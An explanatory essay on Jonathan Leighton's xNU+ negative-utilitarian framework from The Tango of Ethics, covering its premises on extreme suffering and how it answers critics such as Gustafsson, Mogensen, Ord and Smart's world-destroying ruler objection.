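# Jonathan Leighton's "The Tango of Ethics" and the xNU+ Framework

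## What is xNU+, and how does it balance intuition and rationality?

xNU+ is a form of negative utilitarianism that Jonathan Leighton sets out in *The Tango of Ethics* (Imprint Academic, January 2023). Negative utilitarianism is a family of views that aim only or mainly at reducing suffering. Leighton argues that preventing extreme suffering comes first in ethics, and that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for such suffering. He also accepts that people will go on wanting to live, enjoy themselves and avoid directly causing harm, and he thinks a usable ethics has to make room for these desires.

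Leighton came to ethics from molecular biology. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*, he earned a doctorate in biochemistry at the University of Basel in 1995 and later spent several years in the Swiss fragrance industry. He published his first book on ethics, *The Battle for Compassion*, in 2011. In 2016 he founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a Swiss group whose campaigns include one for access to morphine for people with terminal cancer.

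In much of the 2023 book, Leighton argues with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He had talked with them for about ten years, and thought they used everyday notions of "good", "bad" and "value" in rational arguments without examining them. He criticizes, for example, the Quality-Adjusted Life-Year (QALY), a unit of health economics in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of poor health as a fraction. Some effective altruists have recommended it for setting priorities. Leighton objects that when QALYs are added up across a population, several people in severe suffering can count for more than one healthy person (three lives at 0.4 make 1.2). He grants that this may be more a theoretical worry than a description of how economists use the unit.

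The book has fourteen chapters. The early ones deal with intuition, the limits of rationality and the question ethics is meant to answer. The long middle section covers suffering and its measurement, personal identity and the value of existence, and chapter 11 sets out xNU+. Leighton then turns to the main causes of intense suffering, to dilemmas such as war, euthanasia and animal experiments, and to government. He condensed many of the arguments in a later journal paper, *Pragmatically reframing ethics*.

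### The four parts of the name

Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being. In classical utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Imagine a town where a thousand people each enjoy 10 units of happiness while one person endures 500 units of suffering. The total is 9,500, so a classical utilitarian prefers this town to one where all 1,001 inhabitants feel neither happiness nor suffering and the total is zero. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering and prefers the second town. *Managing the moral expansion of medicine* defines negative utilitarianism more loosely, as giving minimising suffering priority over maximising happiness, which leaves happiness some weight.

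Leighton keeps the "U" for utilitarianism in a reduced sense, which OPIS explains as "optimising impact, without aggregating suffering and happiness". Results are what count, and preventing more suffering is better than preventing less, but xNU+ doesn't combine suffering and happiness into a net total.

The "N" stands for "negative" and refers to the framework's focus on suffering. Leighton defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that someone undergoes involuntarily and wants to be rid of. A runner who welcomes the pain of the last mile is therefore not suffering in this sense, or at least the pain does not have the same ethical weight.

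The "x" stands for extreme suffering. Leighton puts literally unbearable suffering at the far end of the scale, where it is so bad that the person would at that moment rather die than go on with it. OPIS contrasts such states with pinpricks and the occasional headache. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, the "x" also signals a limit on adding up pains, because Leighton denies that any number of trivial pains could ever matter as much as one case of agony. He also thinks suffering has an urgency that missing happiness lacks.

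Leighton uses the "+", the unusual part of the framework, to acknowledge that people need and want happy, meaningful lives, and that they hold moral intuitions that a workable ethics must accommodate.

A classical utilitarian might wonder how much utilitarianism is left in xNU+. A single total is attractive because it ranks every outcome against every other, and Leighton gives that up. He acknowledges that when outcomes differ in both how many people suffer and how badly, there is often no rational way to compare them without making an arbitrary choice. xNU+ therefore gives only a partial ranking, which orders some outcomes clearly but leaves many pairs unranked.

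### The tango

The title refers to two ways of seeing the world. The book's description on Shepherd contrasts an intuitive human being who wants to thrive and lead a meaningful life with a detached, rational agent who wants to prevent unbearable suffering. Leighton thinks every reflective person is both. He does not want either to override the other, or to weigh them against each other, because he thinks they concern different things. In the Sentientism podcast interview *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he placed people's wish to be happy and find meaning "on a different level" from the relief of suffering.

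Suppose someone can spend fifty euros on an evening with friends or give it to a charity that supplies painkillers. If pleasure and pain are measured on a single scale, she has to ask whether the pleasure of the evening exceeds the pain the money would relieve. It almost never will, so she would have to stay at home for most of her life or persuade herself that the evening was worth more than it was. Leighton does not weigh her enjoyment against the suffering. From the detached standpoint, the donation prevents suffering and the evening does not, however much she enjoys it. She may still go out, because a human being cannot live permanently from that standpoint, but she may not conclude that her enjoyment made up for someone else's agony.

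The difference between xNU+ and classical utilitarianism shows more clearly in large decisions than in small ones. Leighton asked his interviewer to imagine a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. Nothing about the planet, he argued, creates a need to fill it with life; any urge to do so comes from people. If settlers would mostly be blissful but a few of their descendants would suffer unbearably, a classical utilitarian could approve the project, provided the bliss were great enough. Leighton would not accept the bliss as compensation for the suffering. He lists the spread of sentient life to other planets, where it would bring significant extreme suffering, among the questions on which a clear judgment is most feasible.

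In *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton concedes that the metaphor may seem "intentionally and frustratingly vague", but answers that it rests on a firm commitment that existence does not justify extreme suffering. Those who already exist, he adds, are "condemned to dance". The commitment is firm, but it only limits what people may claim in defence of suffering, and doesn't determine how often the woman with the fifty euros may go out.

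### Ethics without "ought"

Leighton has no list of duties, and he tries to avoid the words "ought" and "should". In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he objects that these words conflate several messages. A speaker may be voicing a feeling, trying to persuade others by appealing to their feelings, reporting that an act fits a particular ethical theory, or picking out whatever seems most reasonable overall. "You should not buy eggs from caged hens" could be any of these. Leighton would prefer to say that caged hens suffer, that buying the eggs pays for more suffering, and that a person acting rationally and compassionately would buy something else.

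With this vocabulary, Leighton also drops moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or feels. He told Sentientism that this does not mean nothing matters. He said that states of experience differ in themselves and that one can state clearly whether a state is good or bad, but that people are "on shakier ground" when they start judging actions.

Leighton relies heavily on that division, but his position is closer to moral realism than his wording suggests. He also writes that, all else being equal, a situation with less suffering is "objectively better" than one with more, and most moral realists would agree. He seems to be realist in tone about the badness of certain states and non-realist about duty. These views are consistent, since one can hold that agony is bad without holding that anyone is obligated to act.

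Leighton mostly uses "rational" and "compassionate" in place of "ought". In his sense, an action is rational if it treats all suffering of the same intensity as equivalent and as deserving the same effort, whoever has it. It is compassionate if it is driven by a desire to alleviate suffering. Economists and decision theorists call anyone rational who pursues their own ends consistently, which includes a consistent egoist. Leighton answers that the egoist is wrong about the facts. Writing as jonleighton on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that compassion follows from rationality once one takes everyone's experience into account and has an accurate view of personal identity, which for him means seeing the separateness of selves as an illusion. A reader who doubts that view of the self will suspect that he has relabeled impartiality, an old moral demand, as rationality.

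The change of vocabulary also moves attention from people to results. OPIS treats ranking people by virtue and sorting acts into "right" and "wrong" as distractions from working out what would prevent the most intense suffering. If someone eats meat and spends her career getting morphine into hospitals, Leighton would ask what effect each activity has and what could improve it, rather than give her an overall grade.

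### What the "+" does

One role of intuition in xNU+ is modest, and few people would dispute it. People often can't compare options rationally, either because no common measure exists or because nobody can foresee an action's long-run effects, so they have to rely on what seems reasonable to them. The "+" goes well beyond this by protecting certain intuitions even when the comparison is clear and goes against them.

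In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, Leighton describes it as, in a sense, a deontological safeguard. Deontology bases ethics on rules about what one may do to others, whatever the results. The safeguard prevents people from treating the prevention of suffering as a licence to injure others. It also guards against asceticism, so that nobody has to give up every pleasure while others are in pain. The intuitions he wants to respect include the desires to preserve existence, to have blissful moments, to create meaning, to respect autonomy, and to avoid causing harm or neglecting visible suffering. He concedes, remarkably for a negative utilitarian, that a viable system has to respect them "even if the consequence is a greater amount of extreme suffering".

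Leighton's reasons for accommodating intuitions are mostly practical. In *The Tango of Ethics*, he argues that thwarted intuitions cause frustration and a sense of injustice, which are themselves forms of suffering and can lead to far worse if they end in conflict. He also thinks strict utilitarianism would make the world seem "totally absurd" to the people who had to live by it. OPIS adds that people need space to thrive if they are to change anything effectively.

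All of these are facts about human beings, so the "+" constrains decisions about humans more than decisions about other animals. Even humans who are not suffering much have preferences and interests that others must negotiate with. With animals, Leighton writes, "we are less subject to such constraints", and compassionate action can focus more directly on preventing their suffering, including by preventing the birth of animals that would suffer intensely. Proposing the same for human births would conflict with some of people's strongest intuitions. The reasoning is consistent but awkward. Leighton holds that suffering matters equally in any species, yet the protections of the "+" depend largely on how strongly humans feel, and they feel most strongly about their own species.

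### Pain relief and animal experiments

Leighton's example of an easy decision is whether to relieve the pain of one person here or several people there. Suppose a clinic has enough morphine for either one nearby patient who needs a large dose or four patients in another town who need smaller doses, and all five are in equally bad pain for equally long. Leighton names three aspects of suffering that matter in setting priorities: intensity, duration and the number of instances. Intensity and duration are equal here, so the morphine goes to the larger group.

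Small changes make the case harder. If the four have a moderate ache and the one is in unbearable agony, the "x" in xNU+ means prioritizing the one, since Leighton denies that many lesser pains can equal such a state. If the one would rate the pain at 9 out of 10 and the four would rate theirs at 7, any choice may be arbitrary. He accepts that people with limited resources will often help the larger number with the milder pain, and calls this neither inherently rational nor necessarily irrational. Even the original version is harder in practice, because the single patient is present, perhaps in full view of the staff, and Leighton lists the reluctance to neglect visible suffering among the intuitions to respect.

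Animal experiments raise the problem of harming some to spare others. Leighton observes that researchers would not be allowed to run painful medical trials on unwilling humans, and that most people find the idea abhorrent, yet such research on animals continues, often with no obvious net reduction in suffering. Under xNU+, he would have scientists refrain unless an objective analysis, free of self-interest, showed that the experiment would be expected to clearly reduce extreme suffering. Such analyses hardly ever exist, he points out, and he suggests that without them, a rights-based approach with much greater respect for individual animals may lead to less extreme suffering in the long run than judging each experiment on its merits.

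This is close to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that produce the best results overall instead of calculating each time. Whether a ban does better depends on the share of experiments that are useless and on how much suffering the useful ones prevent compared with what the useless ones cause. Suppose a committee approves a hundred experiments, of which twenty reduce extreme suffering and eighty only inflict it. Banning all hundred does better unless each useful experiment prevents, on balance, more than four times the suffering that each useless one causes. If committees are as biased as Leighton fears, the useless share will be large and the ban looks good. However, medical benefits are very uneven, and a single experiment that led to a better painkiller could outweigh thousands of useless ones. Leighton offers no data on either quantity and says only that the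 rule "may" do better.

A sufficiently objective analysis could in principle justify the experiment on animals, but the "+" would presumably block it on unwilling humans, even if the analysis were flawless and the pain identical. This is because the intuition against harming people is among those Leighton keeps even when doing so allows more extreme suffering.

### Principle or concession?

The "+" can be read as a means of reducing suffering, though this reading fits some of Leighton's remarks better than others. On this reading, people who feel trampled on become miserable and dangerous, and activists who deny themselves everything burn out, so respecting intuitions reduces suffering over time. His remarks about conflict fit this well. But if someone could secretly violate those intuitions and prevent a great deal of agony without backlash, the instrumental argument would favour doing it,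 whereas Leighton says the intuitions stand even when more extreme suffering results. He could reply that he means individual cases, and that respecting intuitions as a general policy still reduces suffering in the long run. He argues this way about animal experiments, but he defends the "+" as a whole by appealing to what is "viable and acceptable", which is a claim about what people will tolerate.

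Other philosophers make the safeguard a separate principle. Knutsson and Vinding's survey of suffering-focused views mentions theories with one principle about reducing suffering and another about respecting individual autonomy. The website Socrethics describes philosophers who worry about the totalitarian potential of negative utilitarianism and add human rights as a side constraint, which limits what anyone may do to reduce suffering. Such theories can explain why a secret violation is still wrong. Leighton could not easily adopt one, because a free-standing right to autonomy would matter apart from suffering, and he writes in the book that everything that matters ethically, in the sense of there being an inherent urgency to change it, "can be reduced to suffering".

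Leighton's best way to resolve the contradiction is probably his refusal to talk of duties. If nobody is obliged to bring about the best outcome, the "+" need not be a moral principle that overrides the prevention of suffering. It describes how people live, and a sensible reformer works with that. But then Leighton cannot tell a person how far to follow intuition or rationality when the two conflict.

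The choice of intuitions is looser still, since OPIS promises to accommodate "some" of them and gives no test for which. Leighton warns against letting the drive to go on existing, which he calls by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term "existence bias", distort ethical thinking. But he also lists the desire to preserve existence among the things a decision-making system has to respect. The two-level structure allows for both positions, since a bias may be poor evidence about value and still be a fact that planners have to take into account. Intuitions about meat are harder to fit into the framework. Very many people feel strongly that eating animals is normal and acceptable, yet Leighton calls factory farming "entirely unjustifiable", so strength of feeling or popularity cannot be enough to protect an intuition.

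In the Sentientism interview, Leighton hints at a possible filter when he says that an ethical framework should appeal to people's intuitions while asking them to confront reality. Hardly anyone wants animals to suffer, so people who like cheap meat might lose their taste for it after visiting a farm. The test is reasonable, but Leighton does not apply it across his list, and doing so would probably change the list. He wants people to look at extreme suffering because he expects it to weaken their conviction that existence is worth almost any amount of suffering.

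## Why does intense suffering come first?

Leighton's case for putting extreme suffering first rests on four premises. He does not number them, but in *Pragmatically reframing ethics* he presents them in this order:

1. Suffering is an unpleasant, involuntary and unwanted experience, and it is bad in itself.
2. Suffering creates a need for change, while a lack of happiness does not. Happiness for some people therefore cannot make up for extreme suffering in others.
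3. No number of mild pains ever adds up to one agony.
4. The separateness of persons is an illusion, so extreme suffering is intolerable whoever has it.

The definition is fairly uncontroversial. Most of the difficulty comes from the claim about mild pains, because Leighton relies on it to distinguish extreme suffering from ordinary suffering.

### Suffering as unwanted experience

The philosopher Jennifer Corns defines suffering as significant disruption to a person's agency, meaning their functioning as a biological, psychological and social being. Noise so loud that nobody can think, for example, disrupts psychological agency. Because her definition doesn't refer to experience, it implies that someone could suffer without feeling anything unpleasant.

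Leighton agrees that control matters, because an unpleasant state feels involuntary when the person seems unable to change it. But he denies that losing control is all there is to suffering. Someone having a cluster headache, an attack of excruciating pain, suffers from the raw sensation as well as from being unable to stop it. A person can also lose control of a situation, accept it calmly and not suffer. Leighton also wants a definition that does not exclude simple animals or possible artificial beings, which might have comparable experiences without much agency.

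Michael Brady (2022), in *Suffering as Experiential*, offers a better counterexample to Corns. People who have just fallen in love often cannot think straight, eat or sleep, and they neglect their work and friends. Their agency is disrupted, but they feel wonderful. Brady also asks what makes pain bad. By some estimates chronic pain costs the British health service £10 billion a year, but that doesn't explain why pain is bad for the person who has it. Brady thinks it is bad because it hurts, and that there is no more basic explanation. Leighton likewise calls the badness of suffering irreducible.

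Brady defines suffering much as Leighton does, as a negative feeling that the subject minds, but he thinks some suffering is valuable. In his view, someone who has done a terrible wrong and feels only mild regret is responding badly and ought to suffer remorse. Leighton holds that it would be better if even justified suffering did not exist. They disagree about remorse and grief, but perhaps not about agony, since few people would say that remorse has to be unbearable to be fitting.

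The word "involuntarily" is the weakest part of the definition. Suppose a burn patient agrees to painful dressing changes because an infection would be worse. Leighton says such experiences can still count as suffering, since the patient has only picked the best available option. But that is true of most unpleasant things people choose. In practice, the deciding factor is how strongly the subject wants to be rid of the experience, and Leighton uses this to compare physical pain with psychological distress.

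### Urgency and offsetting

Leighton grants that happiness can reduce suffering. It can suppress a pain felt at the same moment and make hardship easier to bear over the years. People who miss out on bliss that others enjoy may also become frustrated, which is a form of suffering. He then sets these effects aside and considers a contented person who craves nothing. She might enjoy bliss, but she doesn't need it in her present state.

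A classical utilitarian would say that she is still missing something. Suppose a drug permanently removed her capacity for joy without her noticing or minding. She would never be in pain, but she would lose decades of happiness, and most people would call that a serious harm. Leighton could attribute this reaction to the intuitions that the "+" protects, but he could not say that her new condition was worse in a way that created an urgent need for change.

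In *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2021) tries to isolate the value of bliss. He imagines that people could feel, just before death, more well-being than all humans have felt so far, in exchange for one pinprick. A commenter objected that if people knew of this in advance, they would fear death less, so the trade would also reduce suffering. The commenter later added that even a secret gift would satisfy many people's wish for a wonderful end to their lives. The blogger suggested limiting the gift to babies, who are too young for such wishes. The commenter admitted finding the original trade attractive, probably even if someone else had to bear the pinprick, but felt more strongly that torture for the sake of bliss is wrong.

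Both reactions are reasonable, and they expose a gap in Leighton's inference. Urgency comes in degrees, and even a pinprick presumably has a little. If happiness cannot offset suffering because nothing urgently calls for happiness, it cannot offset a pinprick either. Leighton's main conclusion is only that happiness cannot formally outweigh the *extreme* suffering of others. To reach that conclusion without implying the same about a pinprick, he has to explain why agony differs from a pinprick in more than degree.

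Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" may support the narrower conclusion less than it seems to. In the story, the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and a few citizens who learn of this leave. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, suspects that readers sympathize with them because the city wrongs the child. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness no longer depends on her misery, but rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness is insufficient to outweigh her misery. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite reaction to a similar case. If Mogensen is right, readers' sympathy reflects a reluctance to harm people, which Leighton already treats as an intuition to accommodate and not as evidence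 about what can outweigh what.

Both sides also appeal to failures of imagination. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people are bad at grasping large quantities, so they mistake suffering that is very hard to outweigh for suffering that nothing could outweigh. He adds that technology might one day produce bliss as intense as torture is painful. Leighton thinks that people who are not in agony cannot fully grasp it, and recommends descriptions and videos as a partial remedy. Both points are plausible, but they support opposite conclusions, and nobody has experienced both extremes in conditions that would allow a fair comparison.

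### Small hills and one high mountain

Leighton uses an analogy to explain why agony is different. A walker can climb many small hills without getting the altitude sickness that a single Himalayan trek can cause, because the height gained is only harmful in one continuous climb. Similarly, he argues, neurons that signal distress create agony only if they fire together in one brain. If a million people each have a mild headache, none of them is in agony.

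This is true, but someone who adds up pains can accept it. They claim that a million headaches could be *worse* than one agony, not that the headaches would produce one. The walker's total ascent adds up across the hills, even though altitude sickness does not. Leighton's analogy illustrates the view that badness doesn't add up, like the sickness, but gives no reason to prefer it to the view that badness adds up, like the metres climbed.

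Leighton's second, more direct argument is that unbearable suffering has a unique quality because it overwhelms even the drive to go on existing. A commenter on the forum post *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* defends a similar idea with biology, arguing that evolution has built a "cliff" between low-priority signals and emergencies. It would take measurements to show that pain has such a cliff. Even if it does, that would not settle how to compare one person beyond the cliff with a million people just short of it.

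The wish to die is also an uneven marker of extreme suffering, because it depends partly on how attached someone is to life. A mother of small children may want to live through pain that would make a lonely man want to die. The threshold is even harder to apply to a pig, which may have no preference about death at all, though Leighton thinks pigs can suffer extremely.

### From torture to headaches in small steps

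Bentham's Bulldog attacks the idea of a difference in kind with a spectrum argument. He starts with one headache as bad as torture, which he puts at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units each would presumably be worse than that one, and 25 headaches of 99,998 units would be worse than those five. If each step lowers the intensity by one unit and multiplies the sufferers by five, the series runs as follows:

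| Step | Units of pain per person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 99,999 | 5 |
| 2 | 99,998 | 25 |
| 14 | 99,986 | about 6.1 billion |
| 99,900 | 100 | a number with 69,828 digits |

The headaches in the last row are benign. If every row is worse than the one above it, and "worse than" is transitive (if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A), then enough benign headaches are worse than torture. The units are only there for convenience. Bentham's Bulldog also describes scalding water that someone cools little by little until it is only a slight inconvenience.

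By the fifteenth step, the series involves more people than the world contains, all still in agony, so the case in the last row will never arise in practice. But Leighton's claim covers any number of pains, so he cannot dismiss the series as unrealistic.

Leighton could answer with a sharp threshold. If it were 10,000 units of suffering, no number of people at 9,999 units could together be worse off than one person at 10,001. He can at least justify where he puts the threshold, which is the point at which someone would rather die. But suffering just below that point may feel almost the same as suffering just above it, and he would have to leave any number of people just below it to spare one person just above it.

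His own wording suggests something less abrupt. He writes that pains stop being the same phenomenon when their intensities are "different enough", which fits his view that many outcomes cannot be ranked. This seems to make neighbouring rows comparable and distant rows incomparable. But not every row can be definitely worse than the one before, because transitivity would then make the benign headaches worse than the first row. Leighton can say that, where the sequence fails, neither row is worse than the other. This is a milder claim than saying that the smaller group in slightly greater pain is always worse.

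Bentham's Bulldog argued that a similar proposal violates either transitivity or completeness, the principle that any two outcomes can be ranked. Leighton has already given up completeness, so he can accept this objection. He still has to believe that at some point in the series, no number of people in very slightly milder pain would be worse than the group one step above them. He also loses guidance in the middle of the scale, for example when the clinic has to choose between one patient at 9 out of 10 and four at 7.

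### Gustafsson's two cases

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) looked for a counterexample to negative utilitarianism that wouldn't also count against classical utilitarianism. In his main case, either everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick, or one person gets a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up pains has to choose the torture once the population exceeds a trillion. Yet the blissful option is more equal, contains less torture and leaves the worst-off person better off.

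Magnus Vinding responds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He points out that the case does not apply to people who deny that pinpricks add up to torture, and he lists Leighton's first book among the works that reject this kind of adding up. He then removes the bliss, so that everyone has a neutral century followed by a minor pain. In this version, the classical utilitarian also has to prefer the torture if the population is large enough.

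Vinding's strongest counterexample compares two worlds. In the first, everyone lives a neutral century. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, the torture and intense pleasure in each of those other lives cancel out, so with enough people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture. Vinding thinks most people would rather live in the neutral world. He cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45 percent refused even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The sample is small, but far more people would presumably refuse fifty years of torture. The case is a good answer to Gustafsson's claim that classical utilitarians face nothing comparable. It does not show that happiness counts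 for nothing, since someone could value happiness and still refuse to accept torture in exchange for it.

Gustafsson poses a second case to people who believe in a threshold. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain just below that level. Someone who believes in a strict threshold has to choose the second outcome.

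Vinding first suggests drawing the line between mild discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second option means a century of discomfort. This would not help Leighton, who draws his line at unbearable suffering and would be condemning everyone to a century barely short of wanting to die to spare one person a moment beyond that line. Vinding adds that classical utilitarians have a sharp line too, because they think the faintest pain matters more than any number of neutral states. But a neutral state has no badness to add up, so that line is much less surprising.

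His other reply is that the priority of extreme suffering does not require a sharp line. This suits Leighton better because the two pains are close in intensity, so he can decide by duration and numbers and choose the century of bliss. However, he must then accept that a step in the spectrum fails.

### Mogensen's derivation

In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen derives a threshold for whole lives from principles that many people who are not negative utilitarians would accept. On the resulting view of which populations are better, some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many excellent lives are added with it. He wants to know what someone has to give up to avoid this view, which he does not endorse.

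He assumes completeness, transitivity and separability, which means that people whom a choice leaves unaffected make no difference to the ranking. He then adds two premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- For any group of good lives, there is some number of lives only just not worth living that would outweigh them.

He first shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as, say, a thousand barely bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as two thousand barely bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise.

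The rest of the proof is short. Call the existing population X and any group of additional good lives Y.

1. For some number n, X is better than X plus Y plus n barely bad lives.
2. One tortured life is worse than those n barely bad lives.
3. So X plus Y plus n barely bad lives is better than X plus Y plus one tortured life.
4. So X is better than X plus Y plus one tortured life.

This argument does not rely on urgency, which makes it useful support for Leighton. But he cannot use all of it, because the step to a single tortured life requires completeness, which he rejects. Mogensen shows that without completeness, the premises establish only that there is some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that good lives cannot make up for. To reach the same conclusion about a single tortured life, Leighton would have to assume from the start that one such life is worse than any number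 of barely bad lives. This is the comparison of the hills and the mountain again, applied to whole lives. Mogensen also evaluates lives as a whole, and may count a long, happy life with one hour of unbearable pain as good, whereas Leighton is concerned with that hour.

One way out of the proof is to measure welfare with two numbers, as some theorists do, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. They add up each number separately, and the trivial total matters only when the deep totals are equal. A tortured life might score −5 on the deep scale, a wonderful life +6, and a barely bad life 0. No number of barely bad lives is then as bad as the tortured life, as Leighton would want, but the wonderful life more than makes up for the tortured one. So even if mild pains never add up to an agony, someone else's happiness might still outweigh an agony.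 To rule that out, Leighton needs either the second of Mogensen's premises or a stronger argument from urgency.

Mogensen himself thinks the greatest cost of the threshold view is what it appears to imply about extinction.

### Selves and moments

Leighton's last premise is that the belief in separate, continuous selves is false, though indispensable in daily life. He cites Buddhist traditions and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Knutsson and Vinding quote the 8th-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva, who drew the ethical conclusion that people should "dispel the pains of all". Leighton applies this conclusion to policymakers, who he says tolerate agonies in others that they could never voluntarily undergo themselves. He argues that if the boundary between self and other is not real, such suffering is intolerable in itself and not only for the person who has it.

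Parfit's view was more moderate than the word "illusion" suggests. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, with no further self behind them. He thought this made it more plausible to ignore the boundaries between lives when adding up benefits and burdens. This is awkward for Leighton, who denies that pains in different individuals add up.

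In his interview with Sentientism, Leighton distinguished two alternatives to the ordinary view of the self. According to open individualism, everyone is the same subject. According to empty individualism, there are only separate moments of consciousness. He called these "two ways of looking at the same issue", but they have very different consequences for his argument. If everyone is one subject, a million headaches all happen to that subject, and so does everyone's bliss. Trading one person's agony for another's happiness would then resemble going to the dentist for later comfort. A commenter on *Against Negative Utilitarianism* made this point and argued that empty individualism makes such trades much harder to defend, even within one life.

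Leighton can keep both of his claims if he treats experience as separate moments. A unified experience has to occur in one brain at one time, but it does not require a self that lasts a lifetime. Mild pains in different people are never felt together in a single moment, and agony is just as bad whoever feels it. Simon Knutsson describes a compatible principle of Joseph Mendola's, which is to improve "the condition of the worst-off moment of phenomenal experience in the world".

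But if badness belongs to moments and does not add up across them, it is hard to see why ten hours of agony are worse than one, or why agony is worse with ten victims than with one. Leighton counts duration and the number of victims among the core aspects of suffering, so he has to let equally bad moments add up to some extent while denying that unequal ones do.

He also relies on the ordinary idea of the self. The contents list in *New book*, his announcement of the book, includes a section titled "Voluntary personal sacrifices don't justify imposing suffering on others". Most people would agree, but if the person who wakes up tomorrow is no more me than a stranger is, then I am also imposing suffering on someone else when I agree to have a painful operation next week.

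## Does xNU+ escape the standard objections to negative utilitarianism?

Leighton devotes one section of chapter 11 to common objections to negative utilitarianism. In *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, he covers them in a single sentence, writing that many people distrust the theory because it seems to deny the value of happiness and because, "if radically interpreted and myopically applied", it could in theory have drastic consequences. Readers have to piece together his answers to particular objections from distinctions he draws elsewhere in the paper and from his interviews and online comments.

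### Smart's ruler

Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with the example of a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people live on, some of them will certainly suffer. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so a ruler who followed Popper's principle would have a duty to kill everyone.

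Leighton concedes much of this as a judgment about outcomes. When his Sentientism interviewer described the view that a universe without value would be better than one with enormous negative value, Leighton called it "entirely valid". He added that someone who really grasped what extreme suffering means would not necessarily design the world as it is. But people already live in it, so he asks what they can reasonably do now, and he denies "any kind of obligation to take destructive steps". The "+" in xNU+ adds respect for people's desire to go on living and for their revulsion at causing harm.

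Smart's argument concludes that the ruler has a duty, so as stated it fails against Leighton, whose framework doesn't include duties, but it is easy to restate without one. A ruler who pitied every victim equally and fired the weapon for their sake would be acting rationally and compassionately in Leighton's sense, and only the "+" in xNU+ counts against firing it.

Leighton might also doubt that the weapon would reduce suffering. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) gives reasons for doubt. If only humans died, more wild animals would live and suffer in their place, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life died, it might evolve again. However, if humanity survived, it might carry suffering to other planets. These uncertainties matter in reality, but a critic can imagine a weapon that ends sentient life for good.

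Knutsson's main reply is that other utilitarians face the same kind of argument. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Classical utilitarians must approve, even if Earth is already a paradise without suffering. They must also approve of killing everyone without replacement if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson thinks life on Earth goes terribly badly overall, and cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Because the experts disagree so widely about such numerous animals, a classical utilitarian can't be sure the total is positive.

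He adds that people find killing least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down an injured animal. Killing to make room for happier beings cannot be justified this way. The comparison helps the negative utilitarian less than he suggests, because the officer shoots only the attacker, whereas Smart's ruler kills billions of people who threaten nobody and want to live.

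The reply works against critics who are consequentialists. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Gustafsson accepts that objections with such counterparts "have little force" in choosing between classical and negative utilitarianism. But the reply doesn't answer someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed. And if the ruler has no replacements available, a classical utilitarian who expects a good future will not use the weapon, whereas Leighton cannot cite the happiness in that future as compensation for the extreme suffering in it.

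### Muzak and potatoes

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a utopia full of love and joy that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants only mild pleasures such as listening to muzak and eating potatoes. There is no suffering before the change and, as Ord intends the case, none after it. Under a theory that counts only suffering, there is no reason to prevent the change, and Ord calls such a theory "devastatingly callous".

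Ord aims this argument at what he calls absolute negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts. Leighton is hard to place in Ord's scheme. His refusal to let happiness outweigh extreme suffering resembles what Ord calls the lexical threshold view, on which happiness counts but cannot outweigh suffering beyond a certain amount. But he also sees no urgency in a contented person's lack of bliss, which is closer to the absolute view.

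Leighton answers by distinguishing what people value from what urgently needs to change. The utopians value their joy, and he wants ethics to respect that. Under the "+", a planner who took it from them against their will would be overriding their desire to thrive. But if the joy faded and nobody missed it, nothing would urgently need to change.

Magnus Vinding defends a stronger position in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He argues that Ord's wording exploits status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. Ord speaks of a "threat" and of people "reduced" to a lower state, which makes readers picture disappointed inhabitants, although nobody in the example is disappointed. Vinding would start with no world and ask whether to create blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. He doesn't think creating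 the untroubled ones is clearly wrong.

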